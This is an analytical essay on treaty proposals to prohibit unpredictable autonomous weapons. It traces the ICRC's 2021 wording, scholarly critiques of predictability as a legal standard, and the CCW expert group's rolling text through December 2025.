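| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Development or only use | "Understood", "predicted", "explained" | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE chair, April 2021 | Weapons with effects users cannot limit as IHL requires | Only use | None | Not named |
| Chile and Mexico, 2021–22 | Weapons with effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Both | All three, joined by "or" | Not in the ban as Anand and Puscas report it |
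| Argentina and others, Roadmap, 2022 | Weapons outside a responsible chain of command "and" contrary to IHL or public conscience | Both | None in the ban; "predictable" among the points of agreement | Named as a possible problem for human control |
| Argentina and others, Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | Weapons outside meaningful human control "and" contrary to IHL or public conscience | Both | None | Only "self-learning", under legal reviews |
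| Finland and others, 2022 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons completely outside human control and a chain of command | Both | None in the ban; all three in the conditions for other weapons | Not named |
| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five "unacceptable" characteristics | Not specified | None, but includes learning beyond human expectations | Described but not named |
| Pakistan, 2023 | Six kinds of weapon, including those with effects nobody can adequately predict, understand and explain | Both | All three, joined by "and" | Named as a cause of unpredictability, not in the ban |
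| Palestine, 2023 | Weapons that target people, and weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control | Both | All three, as requirements for control | Developers "shall" avoid it |

Most of these governments wanted to stop development as well as use, which was one of the ICRC's main aims, but they agreed much less about what should make a weapon illegal.

The GGE adopted none of these bans in 2022. Its report noted that delegations had discussed options ranging from a treaty to no further measures, and recommended that the group "intensify" its work. SIPRI nevertheless judged that the gap between states' positions had narrowed that year. The Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* attributes the lack of a draft protocol to the consensus rule and to opposition from states including Russia and the United States.

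In May 2023 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland helped organise an event on unpredictability alongside the GGE's session. The ICRC suggested afterwards that new rules could draw on the states' own proposals. By November 2025 France, Germany, Pakistan, Palestine and most sponsors of Draft Protocol VI were backing a common text. In Brazil and others' *Working paper* (2025), they called the GGE chair's latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

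## What scholars made of the proposal

Scholars have asked whether predictability works as a legal standard. Rain Liivoja, of the University of Queensland's law school, takes up that question in *Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper forthcoming in the *Australian Army Journal*. Most of the governments that drafted treaty clauses assumed that a treaty could require predictability, but disagreed about where to put the requirement.

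### Liivoja's examination of the standard

*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog in October 2026, traces how the GGE's concept of predictability changed from a technical description of how weapons behave to a possible standard for governing them. The ICRC's texts changed in a similar way. In 2019 the ICRC distinguished two senses of predictability to describe weapons, and in 2021 it asked states to ban unpredictable ones. Because weapons can be more or less predictable, such a ban needs a threshold for deciding which weapons are prohibited.

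Liivoja finds that predictability has two strengths as a standard. It has a basis in existing IHL, and engineers can assess it. Liivoja also identifies four difficulties. The concept is open-ended, criteria for it are hard to set in advance, armed forces benefit from being unpredictable to their enemies, and predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability. Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should spell out the substantive requirements of predictability rather than leave the term undefined.

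The ICRC's 2021 sentence is open to Liivoja's criticism of undefined labels, because it defines none of its terms. The 2024 submission is much less open to it, because it specifies who must predict what, and in which circumstances, and leaves only the required degree of certainty vague. The phrase "adequately predictable", which the GGE has repeatedly considered but not agreed on, is closer to an undefined label.

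The point about the enemy also depends on who must be able to predict the weapon's effects. A munition that varies its route at random is hard for air defences to anticipate, but its user may know exactly which area it will stay in and what it will attack. The ICRC's background paper and its 2024 submission concern what the user can foresee, so they allow this. The 2021 sentence doesn't say who must be able to predict the effects, but nobody could reasonably take it to mean the enemy. There is still a real conflict, because the simplest target profiles are the easiest for users to understand and also the easiest for an enemy to exploit. If a ship's gun fires only at objects above a set speed, an enemy who learns that speed can fly slower.

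Liivoja also observes that national policies on military AI largely avoid the word "predictability". The earlier *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja 2025) compares seven lists of principles, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, NATO, the GGE and two international declarations, each supported by about 60 states. None of the lists has predictability as a heading. Most include reliability, the British list includes "understanding", and those of NATO and one of the declarations include explainability. This is awkward for both the ICRC and its critics. Prediction has the firmest basis in IHL of the three verbs in the ICRC's test, yet governments leave it out of their principles. Several have accepted some version of the other two, but only as non-binding guidance, which constrains a government much less than a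 ban.

### What "predictable" can mean

In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of predictability and understandability by Arthur Holland Michel. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable and how to measure and enforce a threshold. The ICRC proposed its ban eight months after the study was published, without settling either question.

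Liivoja's survey of rival conceptions includes a distinction between technical and operational predictability. Roughly, a weapon is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do in a particular operation. In 2019 the ICRC had instead distinguished a broad sense of predictability, knowing the outcome, from a narrow sense, knowing the process. The broad sense is close to operational predictability, but the narrow sense differs from technical predictability because a weapon can repeat its test performance perfectly without anyone knowing how it works. The landmine on a village path and the navy's opaque weapon on the open sea illustrate the difference.

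| Sense of "predictable" | What people must know | Landmine on a village path | Opaque anti-ship weapon, long tested on the open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (ICRC, 2019) | How the weapon works | Predictable | Unpredictable |
| Technical | Whether it will perform as it did in tests | Predictable | Predictable while conditions resemble the tests |
| Broad (ICRC, 2019) or operational | What it will do in this operation | Unpredictable | Largely predictable |

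A treaty that only required weapons to be "predictable" would let a government choose the meaning of the word that suited its weapon. The ICRC limited that choice by including the words "effects" and "understood" in its recommendation.

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and her co-authors wrote in 2022 of a "predictability problem". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises it as the difficulty of anticipating how AI systems will behave once in use, even when they function as designed. The problem is therefore different from an ordinary malfunction, such as a broken fin on a guided bomb. A classifier that mistakes a muddy truck for a troop carrier may be running exactly the software its developers approved. According to the same summary, Taddeo and her co-authors hold that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. That view fits a rule based on how unpredictable a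 system is better than it fits a ban on a technology.

UNIDIR's researchers were less hopeful about measurement. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports the institute's findings that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. Both vary with the surroundings and the user's ability to understand the system. Developing metrics and standards for them was still an open technical problem. This weakens one of the two strengths that Liivoja sees in the standard, but doesn't remove it. Engineers can estimate how a classifier performs on summer roads, but they cannot give the weapon a single predictability score that holds for every road, season and operator.

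### The missing threshold

The most common complaint about the ICRC's wording is that "sufficiently" sets no threshold. At a side event during the GGE's 2021 session, UNIDIR asked what would count as "appropriate" or "sufficient" predictability and how anyone could measure and assure it. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), S. Kate Conroy, who works on military AI and ethics, says that what is predictable enough is likely to be subjective and to depend on military objectives. An army may therefore accept a lower standard when it badly wants a target destroyed.

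In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, including Taddeo, quote the ICRC's sentence and make a related objection. They argue that predictability is a spectrum, so drawing a line between predictable and unpredictable weapons is not straightforward. However, they do not reject the ICRC's approach. They think the word "sufficient" shows why states need a common way to assess these weapons, and they propose one they adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

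Their method starts with four components of risk. For the loitering munition with the frozen classifier, the hazard includes the classifier's mistakes, the warhead's size, and how far and how long the munition flies. Exposure covers the people and things within its reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, such as having no way to leave the area. Response covers measures that reduce the danger, such as a boundary the munition cannot cross, a remote off switch or an outside audit. The components affect one another, since a longer flight also exposes more people.

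Assessors then combine the likelihood of harm with its severity and judge how solid the evidence for each is. Judging the evidence is the most useful step for machine learning. If a munition has been tested only in summer and its error rate looks low, an assessor planning for winter would have to record that the estimate rests on weak evidence. Finally, a community decides how much risk it will accept, and comparing the assessed risk with that level yields a verdict of prohibited, acceptable on conditions, or broadly acceptable.

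Unlike the ICRC's sentence, the method specifies what reviewers should examine, but it too leaves open how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to define the global community that would decide this. States that make these weapons and people who live where armies will use them probably differ in how much risk they would accept. Whatever level is chosen, the law would still prohibit a commander from directing an attack at civilians.

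Blanchard and colleagues add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if its impact is negligible. The ICRC's 2021 wording could allow such a weapon in some cases. For example, the user of a small munition flying over an empty salt flat may not know which piece of wreckage it will hit but can be confident that it will hurt nobody, so its effects are arguably predictable enough. The 2024 wording would rule out an opaque munition even there.

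The complaint about the threshold is therefore fair for every version of the ICRC's wording. The best reply is that "sufficiently" means well enough to apply the rules of IHL. This explains the purpose of the threshold without quantifying it, but it also raises another complaint.

### Repeating the law on indiscriminate weapons

If people need only enough knowledge to comply with IHL, the ban seems to repeat what IHL already requires. Several governments rely on this argument, and some scholars share its premise. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in *Ethik und Militär*, starts from the position that weapons must already meet basic requirements of predictability and reliability, and that states must test new weapons adequately. Conroy believes responsible armed forces already have ways to apply the law to new weapons. She ranks strengthening legal reviews and other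 existing mechanisms as the easiest improvement to achieve, and thinks it would settle many of the ethical concerns.

Liivoja counts the standard's basis in existing law in its favour. A test based on rules states already accept is easier to defend than one negotiators invent. Whether this basis counts for or against the standard depends on what someone expects of a treaty.

The complaint about repetition also conflicts with the complaint about vagueness, because each is strongest under a different reading of "sufficiently". If the word means "as much as IHL requires", it is reasonably clear, but the ban adds little to the law on use. If it demands more than IHL does, the ban adds a good deal, but nobody has said how much more it demands.

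As worded, the ICRC's ban only partly repeats existing law. It would require armed forces to give up a weapon because they don't know enough about how it will behave, whereas existing law can excuse them for the same ignorance. Spazian and colleagues at UNIDIR explain that if testing and review have given an armed force no specific reason to expect a particular data problem, the people who use the weapon need not plan for that problem, and nobody could reasonably hold them responsible when it causes harm. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail. The researchers call this the paradox of "known unknowns", because people can foresee that something will go wrong but not what.

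The ICRC's test deals with part of this paradox. A reviewer who knows that nobody has tested a classifier in snow could not approve it for a winter campaign merely because nobody has found a specific fault. The reviewer would need positive grounds for thinking its effects in snow were predictable enough. The test does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

Some supporters of a ban overstate what the law already demands. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article published shortly before the CCW's review conference that November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) complains that nobody can fully predict or explain the choices of machine-learning weapons ahead of time "as required by law", citing article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, not full prediction, and it doesn't mention explanation. The ICRC asked only for sufficient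 prediction, so refuting Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim doesn't refute the ICRC's proposal.

### Shells, soldiers and other unpredictable things

Another criticism is that unpredictability is not unique to autonomous weapons. Shells scatter, missiles malfunction, and bombs reach their targets after the situation has changed. Conroy points out that most modern weapons separate a decision from its impact in space and time. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), Wendell Wallach asked whether autonomous weapons are inherently more hazardous than existing ones, and thought that clear definitions of predictability and risk would help answer the question. Engineers had traditionally evaluated weapons by their reliability.

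Blanchard and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved formal limits on predicting artificial systems since the 1950s, and that unpredictable systems are common in mathematics and physics. If perfect prediction is impossible in principle, the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might appear to cover every weapon with a computer in it.

This argument defeats a demand for complete predictability, such as the one in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article. It also has some force against the 2023 joint appeal, which made no allowance for degrees of predictability. It fails against the 2021 sentence because the word "sufficiently" allows for some unpredictability. The mathematical results also give the critics little support. The best known show that no single method can answer certain questions about every program, but they don't stop an engineer from analysing a particular one. Blanchard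 and colleagues themselves say that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, and therefore how unpredictable it can be.

The comparison with soldiers is more difficult. A commander cannot be sure whom a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier will shoot at a checkpoint, and the soldier's account of a shooting may be mistaken or dishonest. Nobody proposes to ban soldiers for being too unpredictable, though many might fail the ICRC's test if it applied to them.

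One answer is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. A soldier must refuse a plainly unlawful order, can recognise a surrender unlike any rehearsed in training, and can stand trial afterwards. The law therefore doesn't depend entirely on the commander's foresight. When a weapon selects the target, nobody makes a fresh legal judgement at the moment of the strike, so more depends on the judgement made beforehand. Spazian and colleagues accept that a duty to understand and anticipate autonomous weapons may therefore place a heavier burden on their users than users of conventional weapons bear.

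Another answer is that soldiers make different mistakes, while a thousand munitions with the same classifier share the same weakness, and an army may not find out until it has launched many of them. Spazian and colleagues also warn that hidden interactions within or between systems can create feedback loops and unintended effects, which may be more likely with machine learning. Rajan and Badman (2025) study autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a separate category. The ICRC prefers a technology-neutral definition, but in practice its test would affect these weapons most.

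These answers justify holding an autonomous weapon to a higher standard than a shell or a soldier, but they don't establish that the weapon will do more harm. Frightened or vengeful soldiers kill civilians too, and a weapon with known errors might kill fewer. The ICRC's test leaves out that comparison because it depends only on whether people know enough about the weapon.

### Reliable but unexplained

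The most serious objection to including "explained" in the ICRC's test is that a weapon may perform well even if nobody can explain its individual strikes. This objection applies to the ICRC's wording. If a weapon is banned for failing any one of the three criteria in "understood, predicted and explained", the ban could remove a weapon that almost never hits civilians.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports a version of the objection by arguing that a system's reliability should be judged only for a given task and user, not in the abstract. By that standard, a weapon can seldom be called reliable or unreliable in general. An opaque classifier might reliably find warships for an experienced naval crew on the open sea, but not trucks for a hurried infantry unit in a town. The ICRC's words "designed or used" allow for the difference in setting. But if the classifier is equally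 inexplicable everywhere, a strict requirement of explanation would exclude it even at sea, where it works.

*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), an article from Georgetown University's law school, goes further and states in a section heading that learning weapons may comply better with IHL without prior human approval. The section discusses inscrutability and a theory of "reasonable predictability", which it attributes to a scholar named Schuller. The claim may have merit for a model that learns while at base, but it is hard to accept for one that changes during an attack, because the objection to the word "explained" in the ICRC's recommendation depends on good statistics, which such a model lacks.

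Even for a frozen model, explanation can reveal what statistics conceal. Suppose the munition's developers photographed troop carriers mostly on dirt tracks and civilian trucks only on paved roads. The classifier has learned to look partly for mud. In tests it wrongly flags 1 civilian truck in 1,000. In the field, 5% of civilian trucks are on dirt tracks, and it flags half of those, while its error rate for the rest is still 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is

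0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026,

or about 1 truck in 38, some 26 times the tested rate. About 96% of the mistakes come from a situation that the tests left out. An engineer who could see that the model relied on mud would know which pictures were missing. The figures are invented, but they show how an explanation can improve prediction, which gives the third verb a purpose besides accountability.

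The example doesn't prove that explanation is indispensable, because testers who thought of photographing civilian trucks on dirt tracks would have found the fault without any insight into the model. The explanation that helps here is also a general one, about what the model responds to. The ICRC wants more in its background paper, where it asks for an account of why the weapon struck a particular person or object.

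*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the advocacy group Article 36, defends a legal requirement of "explicability". The group acknowledges that the requirement would prohibit some systems, and sees this as an advantage. National reviewers would have something definite to examine during development, and courts could more easily judge the use of weapons that remained legal. The group also notes that civilian responses to new technologies have included obligations to explain automated decisions to the people they harm. The analogy has some appeal, since it would be odd to require a bank to explain a refused loan but not an army to explain a destroyed bus. But a bank can usually reconsider a loan, whereas an army cannot undo a strike, so the larger benefit for an army must come from the review beforehand.

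*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares an opaque system that identifies objects for a person with the same system inside an autonomous weapon. The person must still decide what to do, but in the weapon a wrong identification can lead directly to a mistaken attack that people did not foresee and perhaps could not have. This difference supports a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for software that advises a commander.

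Experience with self-driving cars casts doubt on the premise that opaque weapons will be reliable. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI in weapons to have similar problems, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden until conditions expose them. Cummings calls generative and agentic AI, which produce text or plans and act on them, "highly unsuitable" for weapons because they can behave differently from one run to the next in ways nobody controls. If Cummings is right, a weapon that performs very well statistically but can't be explained is mostly hypothetical for now, at least if it relies on generative models. But this argument is about reliability, and a ban on unreliable weapons would address it without also requiring that weapons be explainable.

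One remedy would be to require a different kind of knowledge. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, treats explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency. Liivoja lists the other terms as concepts intertwined with predictability. Both groupings suggest that "explained" combines several demands. A treaty could separate them by requiring a general account of what a model responds to, for reviewers, and a record of each strike, for investigators. Traceability already appears in the American and NATO principles that Liivoja compared. Research may also make it easier to meet the stricter demand that effects be explained, since Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes a growing body of work on making artificial systems understandable to the people who deal with them. Until it does, that demand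 may exclude some weapons that a test of effects alone would allow.

### Checking compliance from outside

Governments cannot see how well a foreign army understands its software, although they can count its missiles or find its mines. Spazian and colleagues report that GGE delegations identified the secrecy of legal reviews, and differences in how states conduct them, as obstacles to reviewing autonomous weapons effectively. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the companies that build these systems fiercely protect their commercial secrets.

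An attack in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn about an autonomous weapon. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis established that the drone had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

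Investigators could therefore identify the hardware, the intended type of target and the absence of a link. To apply the ICRC's test, they would also need to find out whether the operators had tested the drone near tall buildings, how often it had crashed, and whether they could reasonably have foreseen that it would kill people on the way to the tanks. They would have to get this information from test reports and from the people involved. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that when a drone flies without a link because of jamming, no one can verify what it detected, even after the strike. That goes too far if investigators recover the drone and its memory, but an explosion will often destroy both.

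The objection applies more strongly to the ICRC's wording than to most weapons bans, because the test depends on what is known about the weapon. An army could make a lawful weapon unlawful with a software update that did not change its appearance. A ban on targeting people would be somewhat easier to police, since the pattern of strikes offers some evidence of what a weapon is programmed to target.

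Difficulty of verification is still a weak reason to have no rule. States have kept the proportionality rule even though outsiders can rarely check what a commander expected. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either. A rule that nobody can verify may guide governments that intend to comply, give their lawyers grounds to stop a purchase, and press an accused state to produce its test records. But it does little to reassure a government that suspects its rival of cheating, and cheating by rivals is presumably what worries the armed forces most.

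Blanchard and colleagues list measures that would narrow the gap, including mandatory outside audits, certification and compulsory reporting. States that won't disclose their legal reviews are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine targeting software. A more modest rule might require armies to keep test records and strike logs and give them to investigators after a suspected violation. The ICRC did not include such a duty in its 2021 recommendation or in its reasons for the ban.

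### Predictable weapons that do terrible harm

Some critics think the test is too weak because it addresses the wrong danger. Conroy doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes. She argues that humans meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has helped to cause in current wars, and that the AI "did exactly as asked".

A Ukrainian test illustrates her point. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that about two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The user can predict the area and the outcome of such an attack, but that outcome includes the death of any wounded soldier or farmer in the field.

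Conroy's criticism would be decisive if the ICRC had proposed only a ban on unpredictable weapons, but it also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would cover the drones at Bakhmut if they were seeking out soldiers, however well their users could predict the result. IHL already prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. A test of predictability is meant to prevent unintended harm, so it is of no use against commanders who intend harm.

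Castellanos-Jankiewicz would go further than the ICRC for a different reason. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills in a way nobody could foresee while nobody is watching. The operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would therefore impose enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable.

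The ICRC's ban would meet the first of these demands in part. A state could break it by acquiring a weapon it did not sufficiently understand, even if no one had been killed and there was no proof of what a commander intended. The ban would not make companies liable, nor would it identify a person to punish when a state had tested its weapon conscientiously and had good grounds for its predictions but turned out to be wrong.

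## From the 2023 report to the rolling text

While scholars debated the ICRC's standard, the GGE worked on its own rules. On 20 May 2023 it agreed on a sentence describing the autonomous weapons that nobody may use. From 2024 its chair drafted a fuller set of rules, including a ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects.

### The report of May 2023

The GGE concluded that weapons in the area of LAWS must not be used "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with" IHL. In *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, Article 36 called this circular, and Stop Killer Robots called it "a meaningless tautology". The criticism is fair, because the sentence doesn't help a government work out which weapons are incapable of lawful use. The ICRC had at least named unpredictability as a property to look for.

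The word "incapable", like the phrase "under any circumstances" in the American-led draft articles, may exempt a weapon built for fighting in towns if an army could use it lawfully over an empty desert. If "incapable" is read that way, the sentence is weaker than customary law.

The rest of the report was somewhat more substantive. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states agreed that they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of the weapons' operations, and train operators. But they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The ICRC pointed out that this left the scope of all their conclusions unsettled.

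At the GGE's closing meeting of March 2026, a Pakistani delegate recalled how the report became so thin (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He said delegates sat until one or two in the morning, were asked whether they could live with each passage, and deleted almost everything. Observers had been sent out of the meeting earlier that Friday at Russia's insistence, so outsiders cannot easily tell which governments objected to which words.

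### A three-year mandate

In November 2023 the CCW's members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Reaching Critical Will reports that they discussed this mandate only in closed meetings. The wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document, since the "elements" could become part of a binding protocol or a political declaration, or go unused. It also means that a draft of these elements binds nobody, even where it describes something as "prohibited".

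The group had never had a three-year mandate before. Its report was due at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in late 2026, although members preferred the group to finish before the end of 2025. The new chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained to diplomats in New York in May 2025 that agreeing on a legally binding instrument would go beyond the mandate (briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

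In den Bosch introduced a rolling text at the group's second session of 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. He described it as his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. According to its opening lines, the group "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but nothing has reached consensus until everything has. Governments continued to dispute much of the text, so it reflects what the chair thought they might accept more than what they had accepted. By November 2024 it had five sections, or "boxes": a description of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability.

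### The drafts of 2024

The rolling text of 26 July 2024 came closer to the ICRC's recommendation than anything the group had agreed. It barred states from deploying or using LAWS whose effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires. Article 36, which reproduced the text in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), traced this phrase to the draft articles of the United States and its partners. The text also required the effects of LAWS to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and prohibited LAWS that operate without appropriate control or human judgement.

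The list therefore included two of the ICRC's three verbs, "predicted" and "explained", as adjectives. It closely resembled the list in Palestine's 2023 proposal, but omitted "understandable". It was also awkwardly drafted, because a weapon can be reliable but it is hard to say what a reliable effect would be. Article 36 read the four words as properties a system needs so that its users can anticipate and control what it does.

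According to Article 36's briefing note *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), the November version kept all four properties and included a provision the ICRC wanted, restricting LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. Article 36 found two major elements missing: a proper treatment of weapons that target people, and a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects where they use it. The second omission matters because engineers may be able to explain how a weapon works even when the officer who launches it does not know what could trigger it.

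### The May 2025 version and the 42 states

In the version of 12 May 2025, in den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most delegations thought the amount of human involvement a weapon needs depends heavily on the situation. He told the diplomats in New York that no military "has an interest in unpredictable and unreliable weapon systems", and that the difficulty was ensuring human involvement in practice and finding wording everyone could accept.

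The group debated that phrase and the description of LAWS from 1 to 5 September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that on the last day, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. They welcomed its two-tier approach and said that the text, though a work in progress, was already sufficient to fulfil the group's mandate.

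That November, Brazil and others repeated the statement in a working paper that lists the 42 states. All were parties to the CCW, making up about a third of its 128 members, and they included Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Nigeria and Pakistan. China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey are not on the list. Nor are any of the eleven governments that had resubmitted the American-led draft articles that year, although the rolling text's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects used wording from those articles. Under the consensus rule, any of these governments could still block the text.

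The 42 states supported the text as it stood in September. Three months later, the chair changed several of the provisions closest to the ICRC's recommendation.

### The prohibition of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 treats each part of the ICRC's 2021 sentence differently. Box III, paragraph 2 prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use.

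| The ICRC's wording, 2021 | The rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| "designed or used" | Only "use" in the prohibition; a separate paragraph on manufacture and acquisition has a narrower test |
| "effects" | "effects in attack" |
| "sufficiently" | "as required by IHL" |
| "understood" | Moved to a recommended measure on testing and training |
| "predicted" | "anticipated" |
| "explained" | No equivalent |
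| No equivalent | "limited" |

The change from "predicted" to "anticipated" costs little, since the ICRC's own background paper had used the phrase "reasonably anticipate".

"Limited" replaced "controlled", the word used in the July 2024 text. The change brings the sentence closer to article 51(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I, which concerns weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, and to the ICRC's 2024 submission, under which users must be able to predict and limit a weapon's effects. The two words can lead to different results. If the navy's unrecallable munition has fuel for only ten minutes, the navy has limited its effects but arguably does not control them after launch.

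The phrase "as required by IHL" specifies what the knowledge is for, as the draft articles did, and so avoids the ICRC's undefined "sufficiently". But a government can read the whole paragraph as restating its existing duties and keep interpreting them as before. A restatement could still be useful, because a binding version would settle that the rule on uncontrollable effects applies to the United States, if it joined.

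The words "in attack" raise an older dispute about when an attack begins. The ICRC maintains that it begins when someone activates the weapon, which would require the user to foresee and limit the effects of the entire operation. If each strike is instead a separate attack that begins when something triggers it, the user has no decision left to make by the time the test applies. The December text does not settle the question, but the paragraph would protect civilians much better under the ICRC's reading.

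On that reading, paragraph 2 would restrict the loitering munition with the frozen classifier in much the same way as the ICRC's 2021 wording. Commanders who did not know how often it misclassified civilian trucks as troop carriers in snow could not send it over a town in winter. They might be able to send it along a short stretch of road with few civilians, and they could certainly send it over open country with none. The paragraph therefore preserves most of what the ICRC meant by "used".

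### Building a weapon and using it

Box III, paragraph 4 of the December text deals with design and acquisition. States "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL". This goes beyond the 2023 report, which covered only use, but applies the same test.

The test matters for a munition that revises its target profile in flight. Nobody could anticipate its effects over a town, so paragraph 2 would forbid its use there. But a government could argue that the munition is lawful over an empty desert, and that paragraph 4 therefore allows the government to build it, stockpile it and sell it abroad. The ICRC had included the word "designed" in its recommendation so that such a weapon would not be developed. Paragraph 8 of the same box helps somewhat, since designers and developers "must" take the prohibitions into account,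 but they can do that without following them.

Paragraph 4 also has an exception that would let states keep, acquire or transfer forbidden weapons for training and to develop countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary. At an online consultation on 28 January 2026, described by Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, in den Bosch said he had taken this from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Participants objected that the convention is a binding ban on a defined set of weapons, and one noted that he had left out its reporting and transparency duties. The exception is reasonable for countermeasures, because it is hard to learn to defeat a weapon without examining it. But a limit on quantity works less well for targeting software than for cluster bombs, because anyone with one copy of the software can make more.

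### What happened to "understood" and "explained"

Understanding reappears in Box IV, paragraph 4, under which states should ensure that people understand what LAWS can and cannot do in their expected use and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. They should do this through testing, "including realistic simulations", and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. This partly fills the gap that Article 36 had found a year earlier. Box V also recommends that states provide interfaces people can understand and train personnel in the limits of a weapon's autonomous functions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this as a further contribution to users' understanding.

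These provisions are more practical than the ICRC's single word, because they indicate how people would come to understand a weapon. They are also much weaker, because Box IV lists things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". An army that fielded a weapon its operators did not understand would be ignoring a recommendation, and would break the prohibition only if its ignorance also meant that it could not anticipate or limit the weapon's effects. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 4 March, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the words about additional obligations so that the measures could become legal rules.

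The campaign also doubted that simulations would provide the understanding the paragraph calls for. It argued that they can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, but cannot reliably test more complex ones. Whether a weapon is deterministic probably doesn't decide how reliably simulations can test it, for the same reason as in the ICRC's remark about "non-deterministic" AI. A simulation contains only the conditions its makers thought of, so the classifier that looks for mud will pass every run if nobody simulates civilian trucks on dirt tracks.

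The December text does not require anyone to be able to explain a strike. The nearest provision, in Box V, obliges states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have violated IHL. This is a slight improvement on the July 2024 text, in which the equivalent sentence covered only reporting. But the December text does not require the weapon to record what its sensors detected or how it classified the target. After a strike on a bus, investigators might therefore have to find out what happened without any data to work from.

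### Paragraphs 7B and 7C

Box III, paragraph 7 lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Under 7B, those responsible for using LAWS should be able to adequately anticipate and control their effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The prohibition no longer contains the word "controlled", but 7B keeps control of effects as a recommendation.

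Paragraph 7B improves on the ICRC's 2021 sentence by specifying who must anticipate the weapon's effects. It also treats limits as a way to make effects foreseeable, consistent with the example where uncertainty was much lower with 5 civilian trucks in the area than with 200. Unlike the ICRC's 2024 wording, 7B would allow an opaque weapon if the limits on it were tight enough.

Another measure, 7E, would confine LAWS to a defined perimeter and limit their targets to "military objects". The November 2024 draft had referred to objects that are military by nature. "Military objects" is broader and could arguably include an ordinary lorry while it carries ammunition. Read literally, the measure would also keep LAWS from targeting people. But it is only a recommendation, and some participants in the January consultation still asked for an explicit ban on targeting people.

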